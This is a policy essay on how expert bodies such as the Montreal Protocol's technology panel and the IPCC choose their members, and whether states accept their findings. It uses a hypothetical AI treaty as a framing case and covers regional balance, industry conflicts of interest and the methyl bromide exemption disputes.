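# Who sits on treaty expert bodies, and whether states accept their findings: the Montreal Protocol, the IPCC, the UN Committee for Development Policy and AI

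## What treaty expert bodies decide and why their membership matters

A treaty expert body is a group of specialists that states ask to answer technical questions under a treaty or a United Nations mandate. Suppose a future treaty on artificial intelligence sorts its member states into tiers with different duties. States whose most capable AI models pass a set threshold must accept inspections, report large training runs and pay more into a common fund. A panel of twenty specialists determines which states have passed the threshold, and it reports that a middle-sized country, M, has done so. M's officials then find that fourteen of the specialists work in the United States or western Europe, and none works in M's region.

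For decades, states have had to decide whether to accept the findings of expert bodies in fields other than AI. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) advises the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments, and the UN Committee for Development Policy (CDP) reviews which countries belong on the list of least developed countries.

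No AI treaty of this kind exists. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, states agreed only to work towards a shared understanding of risk thresholds, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The agreement also included a channel for AI incidents, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary has since announced the dialogue's launch, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The dialogue does not assign states to tiers. Detailed treaty texts exist only as proposals, such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature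 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley. They concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

### Assessments, recommendations and determinations

Expert bodies produce three kinds of output, and M's position differs under each.

An assessment summarises what is known. It does not by itself change any state's duties, so a government that distrusts it can ignore it. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel), whose forty experts the General Assembly appointed in February 2026, produces only assessments. UN News (2026) describes the panel as having no power to regulate or prescribe policy.

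A recommendation proposes a decision that a political body of states then accepts or rejects. If the panel had only recommended moving M up a tier, M's diplomats could have argued their case again, before people whose job is to weigh interests.

A determination settles, or nearly settles, which duties apply to a state. It takes effect unless a political body overturns it.

The difference between a recommendation and a determination matters even though states have the final say over both. Suppose M has a seat on the political body, and that body acts only by consensus. If the panel recommends reclassifying M, M can block the change by withholding consent. If the panel instead determines that M should be reclassified, the finding stands unless every other state on the body joins M in overturning it, so a single rival can keep it in force.

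The draft by Scher and colleagues mixes recommendation and determination. It bans training AI models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and requires monitoring of training runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. The head of a technical body may change these thresholds immediately if delay would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless an Executive Council approves it, and each Council member has a veto. The Council starts with two members, the United States and China. For those two governments, the technical body's decision amounts to a recommendation that takes effect for thirty days before it needs their approval. For everyone else it is close to a determination, because the other parties have no vote on the Council, and the Council picks which of them may join its debates. The Council also appoints the head of the technical body and can recall them.

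Governments fight harder over membership when a body makes recommendations rather than assessments, and hardest when it makes determinations. With an assessment, a government that dislikes the choice of experts risks some embarrassment and perhaps a slanted public debate. With a recommendation, it risks entering a negotiation at a disadvantage. With a determination, the choice of experts may be the last point at which a government with little influence in the political body can affect the outcome.

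How much room states have to disagree with an expert body also depends on how far its question calls for judgement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a council of AI safety experts that would have to give its approval before states relaxed a treaty's limits. If the council had to estimate the overall probability of catastrophe, a state could disagree without disputing any fact, because it might give mass unemployment more weight against the risk of rogue AI systems, or be more or less cautious than the council. Finke expects states to see this as a limit on their sovereignty and to be less willing to join. Narrower questions, similar to a published list of unsolved problems in mathematics, would leave less room for such disagreement.

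But Finke also points out that conditions that are easy to verify tend to track the real risk less well. In M's case, counting the arithmetic operations in a training run is comparatively mechanical. Yet algorithms improve, and as Scher and colleagues observe, a model trained with a given amount of computation becomes more capable from year to year. A threshold set in operations therefore gradually stops matching the capability it was meant to represent. A threshold set in capability avoids this problem, but then someone has to choose the tests, decide what counts as passing, and decide whether a model that a foreign company trained on M's soil is M's model, and two competent panels could reach different answers.

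### Credibility and legitimacy

M's government might reject the finding because it thinks the panel measured wrongly. Or it might accept the measurement as correct but deny that this panel was entitled to make it. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) treats the first complaint as one about credibility and the second as one about legitimacy. It defines credibility as whether an actor perceives information as scientifically plausible and technically adequate, and legitimacy as whether the actor perceives the process behind it as unbiased and as politically and procedurally fair. People judge legitimacy by who took part, who did not, and how participants were chosen. The paper also discusses salience, or relevance to the decision at hand. A finding that assigns duties to M is plainly salient to M.

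All three are perceptions, so one government may find a report credible while another does not. Cash and colleagues argue that information is likely to have no effect unless it meets a minimum level of each with several audiences at once. A companion article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), reaches the same conclusion about science for development in general. The evidence is mostly comparative case studies of groundwater in the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasting, crop research and North Atlantic fisheries. None of these involves a treaty that sorts states into tiers. The cases are good evidence that information can have credibility or legitimacy without having both, but weaker evidence of how often a government would defy a credible finding that it thought unfair.

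One of the cases is close to M's. A climate research institute at Columbia University in New York, funded by a US government agency, began helping to bring El Niño forecasts to users in southern Africa. Cash and colleagues report that it struggled there as a foreign entity and needed ties to local institutions, which could give the use of forecasts a legitimacy that the institute could not. Farmers also got the forecasts late and did not know how to interpret them. The IPCC's founders had put credibility first, and participants from developing countries made a similar complaint that too few of the scientists in the early IPCC came from the developing world.

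The reverse failure would occur if each region of the world elected four of the panel's twenty members by open vote, but none of the twenty had ever tested a large AI model. M could hardly fault the procedure, but no engineer would believe the panel's findings.

Legitimacy and credibility sometimes come from different sources. *Institutional partnerships enable long-term use of Earth observations in water security* describes a programme that supplied data for water management through regional hubs. It gained legitimacy by placing the hubs inside respected regional institutions, and credibility by working with leading scientists. A panel cannot separate the two as neatly by choosing some members for their skill and others for their origin, because who sits on it also affects its credibility. Cash and colleagues note that people who cannot check a technical claim judge it by proxies, including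 who took part. Most foreign ministries cannot rerun a test of a frontier model, so they may judge the result by the list of panel members.

### What a list of names can show

Many expert bodies appoint their members in a personal capacity, which means that members speak as individuals and take no instructions from a government or an employer. The rule doesn't cover who pays a member's salary, where she trained or which government nominated her, and states do consider these things. When the General Assembly appointed the UN AI Panel, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. People want such bodies to be independent of industry as well as of states, as Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* points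 out. For AI, independence from industry may be harder to achieve, since companies build the models and employ many of the people who understand them.

UN bodies mostly use five regional groups of states to distribute seats. The United Nations' *Groups of Member States* explains that the groups were formed to make the geographical distribution fair. The group sizes below are from *Self-designated regional groups at United Nations Headquarters*, with the United States counted in the Western group. The other two columns show how a panel of twenty would be divided if each group had the same number of seats, and if seats were proportional to the number of states in each group.

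| Regional group | States | Equal seats | Seats by number of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 54 | 4 | 6 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 4 | 6 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 4 | 2 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | 4 | 3 |
| Western European and other | 29 | 4 | 3 |

So "balanced by region" has at least two meanings, and an African government has reason to prefer the last column. The regional groups are also a crude guide to which countries are rich or technically advanced. In the United Nations' *Regional groups of Member States*, China, Japan, Singapore and South Korea share a group with Nepal and Tuvalu. The United States formally belongs to no group but is counted in the Western group for elections. A panel could fill all its Asia-Pacific seats from countries with large AI industries and still satisfy a regional rule. Some bodies add other categories for this reason. UNFCCC's *Nomination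 charts* shows that the UN climate convention has separate charts for least developed countries and small island states.

A member's region can be defined by nationality, meaning citizenship, or by affiliation, meaning the country of the institution where the member works. A Kenyan citizen who runs a laboratory at a Californian university is African by nationality and American by affiliation, so a panel can look well spread on one count and lopsided on the other. Citizenship matters to a government that fears divided loyalties, while affiliation is a better guide to whose data, colleagues and funding a member has every day. According to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, four of the forty members of the UN AI Panel hold their main posts at large US technology firms. That figure counts affiliation, so it doesn't depend on the members' citizenship.

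Rules on balance also differ in how strictly they bind. A quota sets a number, and a slate of candidates that misses it is invalid. A target also sets a number, but a panel that falls short can still do its work. A general aim, such as a promise to pay due regard to geography, sets no number, so nobody can show that a given panel has failed to meet it. A quota would have let M challenge the panel before it reported, but under a general aim M can only complain afterwards, when the complaint looks like resentment at the outcome.

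### Expertise against balance

If sixteen of the world's twenty best judges of advanced AI models' capabilities worked in the United States or China, a panel chosen on expertise alone would include all sixteen. The figure is invented, but the most capable models do come from those two countries. If each regional group instead had four seats, with members counted by affiliation, the two countries could hold at most eight seats, four through the Western group and four through the Asia-Pacific group. Even then, Canada, Britain, India and Japan would have none. At least eight of the sixteen would lose their places to less skilled people.

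*Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warns that scientists in poorer countries may already have too few resources to take on unpaid panel work, and that this threatens the quality of the research and of any policy built on it. It also asks whether such initiatives are meant to produce the best possible research or to distribute AI's benefits more widely. Paying panel members would address the first concern, but the second is harder to dismiss because a body that serves both purposes will sometimes have to choose between them.

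In negotiations, states' positions on how to choose experts can reflect their own interests as well as their views on expertise and balance. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, reports that the bloc wanted governments to have a larger part in nominating the UN AI Panel's experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence, arguing for independence. That argument is reasonable, but it also suits states whose experts would do well in an open competition.

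One proposed solution is to create two bodies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested an advisory council of forty member states and a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts. This works fairly well for assessments, where the council can shape the questions and the committee can answer them. For a determination, it shifts the conflict to which body has the final say on whether M is over the threshold.

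Cash and colleagues argue that the trade-off is not fixed. They say wider participation can damage credibility if the science comes to look political, but that including scientists from developing countries in an assessment dominated by the North can raise its credibility by adding missing knowledge.

That last point leads to a more radical objection, that the ranking itself was wrong because local knowledge is a form of expertise. The groundwater case supports this, since landowners above the aquifer could dismiss a state survey by well-qualified geologists by saying that outsiders did not understand local conditions. In southwest Nebraska, by contrast, farmers helped to set the questions for a computer model of the aquifer, local technicians supplied measurements from the wells, and both farmers and state officials found the model credible. *'It's like these scientists own the rains'*,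 a study of disaster warnings in Malawi, argues that institutional authority and funding help to determine what counts as credible in the first place, and that models validated abroad often displace local knowledge. If so, a ranking with sixteen Americans and Chinese near the top may partly reflect who drew it up.

In M's case, the objection has force for some of the panel's questions but little for others. A model's score on a fixed test of programming skill does not depend on the country where the test is run, so a specialist from M's region has no special advantage in judging it. But the panel also had to decide whose model it was, who controls the data centre, and whether M's government could in practice direct what happens there. A specialist who knows M's companies, ministries and laws may well be the best-qualified person to answer those questions, and a panel chosen for its skill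 in testing models could easily lack one.

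## The Montreal Protocol's technology panel

A panel on ozone-depleting chemicals needs some members who can judge how well a substitute works and others who know whether a flower grower in Kenya could use it. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) advises the parties to the Montreal Protocol (the states that have joined it) on what could replace each of the chemicals they have promised to give up by fixed dates. According to the *TEAP Primer*, a guide for new delegates by the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, the parties created the panel in 1990 by merging two earlier ones. It now has five technical options committees, which cover foams, fire suppression, medical and chemical uses, refrigeration, and methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil, warehouses and mills.

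TEAP may not recommend policy or judge a country's national plans, but it makes technical recommendations when the parties ask for them. Article 5 of the treaty gives developing countries later deadlines, so diplomats call them Article 5 parties.

### Filling a seat

The current rules date from 2012, when the parties annexed them to decision XXIV/8. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, TEAP has about 18 to 22 members. They include two or three co-chairs of the panel, two co-chairs from each committee, and two to four senior experts in areas the others do not cover. Each committee has about 20 members. The goal is for about 50 per cent of the members of the panel and of each committee to come from Article 5 parties.

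To fill seats, TEAP and its committees publish a table at least once a year of the expertise they have and the expertise they lack. The Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP expertise required* (2026), valid as of May, includes a request for someone from Pakistan who knows about halons, a family of fire-extinguishing gases, in merchant ships and shipbreaking yards. The foams committee wants people who know how factories in India and China make extruded polystyrene. The refrigeration committee is not looking for anyone. Several entries name a place because the knowledge is there, so for those seats there is no need to choose between geography and expertise.

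A government then nominates a candidate through its national focal point, the office that handles the treaty. TEAP's co-chairs may suggest names, but the focal point of the candidate's country has to agree. An expert who has fallen out with her own government is therefore unlikely to join TEAP, however well qualified she is. Under a later decision, the Secretariat also posts the nomination forms for other parties to read before they decide.

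The Meeting of the Parties, the treaty's governing assembly, makes the appointment, for up to four years. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIX/20*, for example, the parties endorsed Ian Porter of Australia and Marta Pizano of Colombia as co-chairs of the methyl bromide committee for four more years, and four senior experts for one year each. They also encouraged governments to consult the matrix before nominating senior experts, which suggests that some had not been doing so.

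The rules call for "reasonable turnover" but don't limit the number of terms. Pizano had already served between five and ten years on the methyl bromide committee in 2004, according to a membership list in the Ozone Secretariat's *Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee* (2004). She still co-chairs that committee and now also co-chairs TEAP. Such long experience is valuable to a panel whose files go back decades, but long tenures also mean that a government hoping to change the panel's outlook may wait a long time for a vacancy.

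The panel's size and the 50 per cent goal predate the current rules. Both appear in the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP)*, which the parties adopted in 1996, but much of the rest of those terms has since changed.

| | 1996 rules | 2012 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Nominations to TEAP | Go to TEAP, which makes a recommendation to the parties | Go to the Meeting of the Parties |
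| Length of term | Whatever the parties determine | Up to four years, renewable |
| Senior experts | 4 to 6 | 2 to 4 |
| Committee size | About 20 to 35 | About 20 |
| Dismissal | Two-thirds of the co-chairs | Two-thirds of TEAP |
| Conflicts of interest | Yearly disclosure under a short code | Yearly disclosure, a definition of conflict and a procedure for recusal |

The first row, on how members are chosen, matters most. Until 2012 the panel screened candidates for its own seats. Now it can advertise a gap in its membership and suggest someone to fill it, but governments nominate the candidates and choose among them.

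### The share from developing countries

The panel comes close to its goal. The Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Members*, whose declarations nearly all date from early 2026, lists 21 people, ten of whom (48 per cent) come from Article 5 parties. One of the ten is listed under Lebanon but lives in Canada, so a count by residence gives nine.

The ten are less widely spread than the percentage suggests. Three are from Brazil, two are from China, and none is from sub-Saharan Africa. The panel as a whole has no members from eastern Europe. None of this breaches the goal, which depends only on whether members' countries fall under Article 5.

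Members from developing countries also hold fewer of the posts with power over appointments. Five of the thirteen committee co-chairs come from Article 5 parties, and both co-chairs of the fire suppression committee come from developed countries. Five of the six senior experts come from Article 5 parties, but six is already more than the rules provide for. Without the senior experts, five of the panel's fifteen members would come from Article 5 parties.

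Committee co-chairs appoint the other members of their committees, in consultation with TEAP. A government may nominate someone, and the co-chairs must consult the focal point of a candidate's country, but no meeting of governments votes on the list. The parties therefore do not choose most of the people who write the detailed findings. TEAP must forward a committee's final report to the parties unchanged except for editorial and factual corrections that the committee's co-chairs accept, though it may attach comments.

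This arrangement lets a co-chair who needs a shipbreaking specialist recruit one without a vote, and it makes it hard for a group of states to pack a committee before an awkward finding. If states voted on members, twenty seats on each of five committees would give diplomats a hundred appointments to trade. The drawback is that a government unhappy with a committee's make-up can respond only indirectly, by offering better candidates or by opposing a co-chair's renewal, which may be up to four years away.

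### Safeguards and their limits

Members serve in a personal capacity and may not represent a party to the treaty as delegates while they serve, but they can be civil servants. One of TEAP's three co-chairs works full time for the US Environmental Protection Agency. She has declared that she does not develop significant US policy positions for the treaty's meetings.

Every member must disclose their interests each year and report any material change within 30 days. The disclosures cover patents, shares, jobs, consultancies, advice to governments, research grants and who funds the member's attendance. They also cover the interests of partners and dependants. A member may withhold details for reasons such as national security or commercial confidentiality, but must say so and take no part in any discussion of related topics.

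The declarations are public and can be more informative than the membership list. The Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Replenishment Task Force (Decision XXXVII/6) Members* includes a 2025 declaration from a co-chair of the fire suppression committee, who was then a chief engineer at Collins Aerospace, which makes fire suppression systems for aircraft. His 2026 declaration describes him as retired, but the list beside it still gives Collins as his affiliation.

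A member has a conflict of interest if a reasonable person would think that a current interest impairs or appears to impair the member's objectivity, or gives someone an unfair advantage. Strong opinions do not count as a conflict. The member and the co-chairs first try to settle a conflict by consultation. They can call on an advisory body of senior officers of the treaty's meetings, and TEAP can request an outside mediator. If that fails, three-quarters of TEAP, excluding the member concerned, can recuse a panel member from a defined area of work. A committee's co-chairs can recuse an ordinary committee member, who may appeal to TEAP.

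Excluding a member with a conflict of interest from a discussion takes a three-quarters vote. On a panel of 21, that means 15 of the other 20 members, so six can block it. Dismissing a member takes only two-thirds of TEAP, or 14 of 21. On paper, it is easier to expel a member than to keep her out of one topic, although a dismissed member can appeal to the next Meeting of the Parties.

TEAP and its committees write their reports by consensus, and the reports must reflect minority views. A recorded dissent by a qualified member is very useful to a state that doubts a finding, because it shows that the doubt is more than self-interest.

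Outsiders see little of how the experts reach that consensus. Observers may not attend meetings, and only members and people they designate may see drafts. This protects members from lobbying while they work, but it also means a government can't tell whether a number changed between the first version and the last, or why. Anyone may send in information, and the experts may invite that person to speak. The public can also comment on a finished report, and the committee's co-chairs must respond. Meetings and reports are in English only, which narrows the field of candidates in much of Latin America, French-speaking Africa and Asia.

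### Exemptions for methyl bromide

In the mid-2000s the methyl bromide committee came close to making determinations. Developed countries had to give up the gas by 2005, except for uses that the parties exempted as "critical". A use qualified only if its users had no technically and economically feasible alternative and losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market. Countries nominated uses crop by crop and building by building. The committee could recommend a tonnage, decline to recommend it, or report that it lacked the information to assess the nomination. TEAP reviewed the committee's findings, and the Meeting of the Parties decided.

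Formally, the experts only made recommendations. But fumigation was banned unless the parties agreed to an exemption, so a country that wanted to fumigate strawberry fields in 2005 gained nothing by blocking a decision. Without one, its growers had to stop. The country needed the other parties' agreement, and the committee's figure was the obvious one to agree on.

In the first round, at a special meeting in March 2004, the parties approved 13,256 tonnes for 11 countries for 2005. They followed TEAP's recommendations for every country except Spain, according to the *Summary report, 24–26 March 2004* (2004) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that covers UN environmental talks. Spain had asked for more for its strawberries. The committee replied that it could not go beyond its published report, but the parties approved the extra tonnes anyway.

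The round for 2006 went less smoothly. In November 2004, in Prague, the parties gave final approval to about 11,740 tonnes, in line with what TEAP had recommended that October. That left 3,045 tonnes in dispute, across 36 portions of nominations that the committee had not supported. The United States accounted for 72 per cent of the disputed amount. The committee had also been unable to assess four nominations for another 430 tonnes, which brought the total sought to roughly 15,200 tonnes.

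The parties postponed a decision on the cuts. They approved the disputed tonnage provisionally, told the committee to reassess it, and called another special meeting for July 2005. Since the exemptions were for 2006, the provisional approval would lapse before any grower could use it. The Ozone Secretariat's *Note by the Secretariat* (2005) reports that the countries sent no new information for 17 of the 36 disputed portions, and in several cases lowered their own requests. The committee now recommended 1,084 of the 3,045 tonnes, and 191 of the 430 that it had been unable to assess, which brought its recommendations for the year to about 13,000 tonnes.

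The Ozone Secretariat's *Critical use exemptions* (2005) records what the parties granted in July. The table below shows the amounts, in tonnes, for six uses at each stage of the round. The amount sought is the portion agreed in Prague plus the portion left in dispute.

| Use | Sought | Recommended and agreed in 2004 | Added in July 2005 | Total granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field peppers, United States | 1,501.4 | 806.9 | 436.7 | 1,243.5 |
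| Mills and processors, United States | 506.0 | 394.8 | 66.9 | 461.8 |
| Field aubergines, United States | 102.2 | 81.3 | 0.9 | 82.2 |
| Green peppers, Japan | 164.0 | 98.4 | 65.6 | 164.0 |
| Flour mills, Canada | 34.8 | 27.8 | 7.0 | 34.8 |
| Strawberry runners, Australia | 37.5 | 30.0 | 7.5 | 37.5 |

Japan, Canada and Australia got everything they had sought for these uses. The United States got part of what it had sought, but for aubergines it got almost nothing beyond the first recommendation. Italy, which had 554 tonnes in dispute, does not appear on the July list. The United States also received 189 tonnes for two uses that had been on neither of the Prague lists, ornamental plants and dry-cured ham. This was close to the 191 tonnes the committee had recommended for the nominations it could not assess at first.

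Political pressure won the nominating countries a second hearing, which gained them over a thousand tonnes. But when the parties wanted a different number, they sent the question back to the committee instead of setting their own. They treated the committee's figure almost as a ruling that could be appealed.

### The quarrel over methods and membership

In Prague several nominating countries called the committee's 20 per cent cuts for 2006 arbitrary and accused it of making policy, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 22–26 November 2004* (2004). The US delegate doubted that the recommendations rested purely on technical and scientific grounds. The committee replied that it had assessed each nomination individually and had not tried to make policy.

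The tonnages give each side some support. In 14 of the 36 disputed cases, the committee did not support 19 to 21 per cent of the amount sought, which is too many cases to be a coincidence. In the others, the unsupported share ranges from 3 per cent, for Italian melons, to 50 per cent, for Australian packaged rice. The committee seems to have used a rule of thumb and adjusted it when it had specific information. That is a reasonable way to get through dozens of nominations in a few weeks, but the complaint about policy also has some merit. A standard percentage can easily combine a mostly technical judgement about how quickly growers can adopt a new fumigant with a political one about how quickly a treaty should make them do it.

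The parties had already begun to argue about who sat on the committee. At a special meeting in March 2004, they noted in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision Ex.I/5* that only about 30 per cent of its members came from Article 5 parties, well short of the goal, and ordered a review. The working group that carried out the review had 12 government representatives from Article 5 parties and 12 from other parties. In June 2004 the committee had 39 members, 12 of them from Article 5 parties.

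The United States was among the loudest critics of the committee's cuts, although it had eight of the 39 members, five of them employees of US government departments or agencies. Those eight worked in a personal capacity, and the US government evidently did not feel bound by their agreement. This is a single case, and American growers had a lot to lose, but it suggests that a state with many nationals on an expert body may still reject a finding that would cost it enough.

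Developing countries worried instead about the size of the exemptions being sought. Only developed countries were asking for them, since developing countries (the "Article 5 parties") had until 2015 to phase out methyl bromide. From outside, the process could look lenient. The committee's co-chair had explained in March that the committee gave a nominating country the "benefit of the doubt" when it could not verify a claim. Brazil warned that such large requests could undermine developing countries' own efforts to phase out the gas. In Prague, Kenya complained that some Article 5 parties were being labelled non-compliant for slightly exceeding their small limits, while richer countries sought large exemptions. The Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth (2004) reported the outcome under the words "poisonous exemption".

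The reforms that the parties adopted in Prague dealt with both complaints, though not equally. Most of them, set out in the Ozone Secretariat's *Review of the working procedures and terms of reference*, concern method:

- The committee sends its initial findings to the nominating country before it meets, and the country can respond.
- A country facing a cut or a rejection can submit more evidence, and the committee must then reassess the case.
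- The committee must publish its standard assumptions and submit them to the parties for approval every year. It may not apply one where a country has shown that its circumstances differ.
- When it proposes a cut, it must cite evidence that alternatives work in similar conditions. When it treats two countries differently over the same use, it must explain why.

The third change, which goes furthest, gave the parties control of the general assumptions and left individual cases to the experts. This division is sensible because a state can argue about an assumption before it knows exactly whom the assumption will hurt. It also answers the charge that the experts were making policy, since the parties have now approved any policy in the assumptions.

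The parties were more cautious about membership. They told the co-chairs to prefer candidates from Article 5 parties over others with "equivalent expertise and experience", and to aim for a balanced committee within two years. This tie-break protects the committee's technical standard, but it has no effect when the best-qualified candidates keep coming from the same few countries. The parties also asked for a public matrix of missing skills, which addresses the problem earlier by showing governments whom to look for. They agreed that members should declare their interests on a form the parties would approve, but left out the details, which the 2012 rules later supplied.

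### Members from industry

Some members of TEAP work for companies whose products the panel discusses. A co-chair of the medical and chemicals committee is a senior manager at AGC, a Japanese company that makes HCFCs and HFCs, which the treaty restricts, and newer substitutes. AGC pays for him to take part. Another co-chair of the same committee volunteers for a Chinese trade association whose member companies make ozone-depleting substances, HFCs and their alternatives. A co-chair of the foams committee is a director of global policy at Trane Technologies, an air-conditioning manufacturer, which funds her participation. All three disclosed these ties, which the rules permit.

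The obvious objection is that such people judge their own employers' products. Even an honest employee who has spent twenty years making one chemical work may overestimate how hard it is to do without it.

The usual reply is that only people in the trade know whether an alternative works outside a laboratory. The parties seem to agree, since their 2004 review of the methyl bromide committee asked for members with "practical and first-hand experience" of replacing the gas. The committee then had 39 members, of whom 16 were government researchers and only two worked for fumigation companies. Members with a financial or professional interest in the outcome of a nomination already had to stay out of all discussion of that nomination.

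Some companies can also gain from a faster phase-out, because they hold patents on substitutes for the old chemical. AGC sells both old chemicals and substitutes. If a committee includes makers of the old product and makers of the new one, each has a reason to point out the other's exaggerations. Countries with no such industry have no companies of their own among these rivals, and have to hope that the competing interests cancel out.

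The reply shows that a panel needs industry's knowledge, but not quite that people from industry need full membership, let alone a co-chair's power to appoint others. Under the 2012 rules, a recused member may still answer questions, and outsiders may present information. But answering questions helps only if the remaining members know what to ask, and on a narrow subject such as fumigating flour mills they may not. The current rules are a workable compromise for single decisions, but they protect less well against a slant throughout a committee's work, because recusal applies to a defined area and a general outlook does not count as a conflict.

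### Who pays

The treaty's trust fund pays for members from Article 5 parties to travel to meetings. In 2004 the methyl bromide committee's budget for one meeting included $55,000 in travel and daily allowances for 11 such members, or $5,000 each. Members from developed countries had to find their own money, usually from the governments, organisations or companies they worked for. With rare exceptions, members worked unpaid.

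The parties relaxed this division slightly in Prague. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVI/5*, they acknowledged the methyl bromide committee's heavy workload and agreed to provide financial help, including travel costs for one co-chair from a developed country. Both Australian members of TEAP now receive some support through the Secretariat. Most of their colleagues from developed countries still rely on an employer, a government or a trade association. One American co-chair of the fire suppression committee declares funding from the US government and from an industry coalition whose recent contributors include oil and chemical companies.

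Paying for travel has clearly helped people from developing countries take part, since they could hardly make up 48 per cent of the panel if they had to buy their own tickets. It also affects who comes. Of the ten members from Article 5 parties, six describe themselves as independent experts or consultants, three work at universities and one volunteers for the Chinese trade association. None lists a manufacturer as an employer. Several have worked for the UN agencies that carry out the treaty's projects in developing countries, so they have wide experience but also an interest in how much money those projects receive.

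The unpaid work is probably the larger obstacle. Between meetings, members draft chapters, run models and answer governments' questions. A consultant or professor can fit this around other work more easily than a factory engineer can. The 2026 matrix lists a need for polyurethane specialists from southern Africa, the Middle East and Latin America, especially from small and medium-sized firms. Such a firm would have to lend the panel one of its few technical staff for up to four years while still paying their salary.

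## How the IPCC selects its authors

Unlike TEAP, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) writes assessments rather than recommendations. But its 195 member governments care who writes its reports because climate negotiators use them.

Three working groups produce the main volumes. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II the effects of climate change and ways to adapt, and Working Group III ways to cut emissions. In each chapter team, coordinating lead authors organise the work, lead authors draft the sections, and review editors check that the team has dealt with reviewers' comments. All are volunteers. Governments elect a small board of scientists, called a bureau, for each working group.

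### From 3,771 nominations to 664 places

The IPCC (2013) set out its selection procedure in Appendix A to its governing principles. Governments and observer organisations (outside bodies admitted to IPCC sessions) nominate experts, and the bureau of each working group chooses among them. The bureau may also choose people who were not nominated if it knows their published work. It should aim for a range of expertise and views, a spread of regions, a mix of newcomers and veterans, and gender balance. Only the regional aim includes a number, which is at least one author, and normally two or more, from developing countries. Most Working Group III chapter teams have 10 to 21 authors, so this minimum is far below TEAP's goal of 50 per cent.

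The call for nominations for the Seventh Assessment Report opened in March 2025 and closed on 17 April. Shortly before the deadline, the bureaux held almost 20 webinars in several languages for regions such as West Africa and the small islands.

Most applicants went through their country's national focal point, often the environment ministry or the weather service, which decides whose names to send on. Tandon (2023), in *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*, quotes Adam Standring, a sociologist who had interviewed dozens of IPCC authors. He said that some governments simply collect CVs, while others make their own selection first, and that in some countries the process is essentially political and applicants have to be "friendly" to the government. Applicants whose government won't nominate them can seek nomination by an observer organisation, an option TEAP's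 candidates do not have. In the current cycle the bureaux chose five people nominated by Future Earth, a research network.

The bureaux then narrowed the lists in rounds. According to the IPCC's *Report by Working Group I* (2025), staff first sorted that group's 1,019 nominations by field. Bureau members spent three weeks identifying 15 candidates for each chapter, then cut these to about nine. They agreed on the coordinating lead authors on 10 June and met in Geneva on 30 June and 1 July to complete the teams. In Working Group II, each bureau member picked 60 people for the whole report from a list of 1,541, according to the IPCC's *Report by Working Group II* (2025). Working Group III, like Working Group I, chose its coordinating lead authors first, according to the IPCC's *Report by Working Group III* (2025). Each bureau must report to governments on how far it met the aims in Appendix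 A, but governments do not vote on the names.

In August the IPCC (2025) announced 664 authors and review editors, about 18 per cent of the 3,771 nominees. The table below combines the three groups' figures. "Economies in transition" are mostly former communist countries in eastern Europe and central Asia.

| Working group | Nominated | Chosen | Nominees from developing countries or economies in transition | Those chosen from such countries |
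|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1,019 | 193 | 48% | 46% |
| II | 1,541 | 249 | 51% | 56% |
| III | 1,211 | 222 | 49% | 51% |
| All | 3,771 | 664 | 49% | 51% |

The figure of 3,771 is the sum of the three lists, and Working Group II reports that many experts appeared on more than one. There were therefore probably fewer people than that, and an individual's chance of being selected was probably somewhat higher than 18 per cent.

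The last two columns are close, so the bureaux's choices did little to change the balance among the nominees. They chose about 18 per cent of the nominees from developing countries and economies in transition, and 17 per cent of the rest. A government that wants more authors from its part of the world would therefore gain most by getting more people nominated. In Working Group I, developing countries and economies in transition supplied 40 per cent of the nominees for the previous assessment and 48 per cent for this one. The webinars may have contributed to this increase, but it can't be attributed to them from these figures alone.

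Nominees' chances varied more by region. Working Groups I and II together chose 23 per cent of African nominees, 15 per cent of Europeans and 11 per cent of Asians (73 of 670). The two groups' reports do not explain the difference, and an Asian government could reasonably ask about it.

The IPCC also replaces its experts faster than TEAP does. Of the 664 experts, 414 (62 per cent) had never held one of these posts before. A government unhappy with one assessment's authors can hope for a largely different set in the next, although it may have to wait five to seven years.

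### Citizenship and place of work

The IPCC's *Gender Action Team* (2026), a progress report to governments, states that 51.4 per cent of the 664 authors come from developing countries or economies in transition. Tandon (2025), in *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, counted the same people for Carbon Brief, a climate news site. They divide evenly between the global north and the global south by citizenship, but only 280 of them, or 42 per cent, work in the global south.

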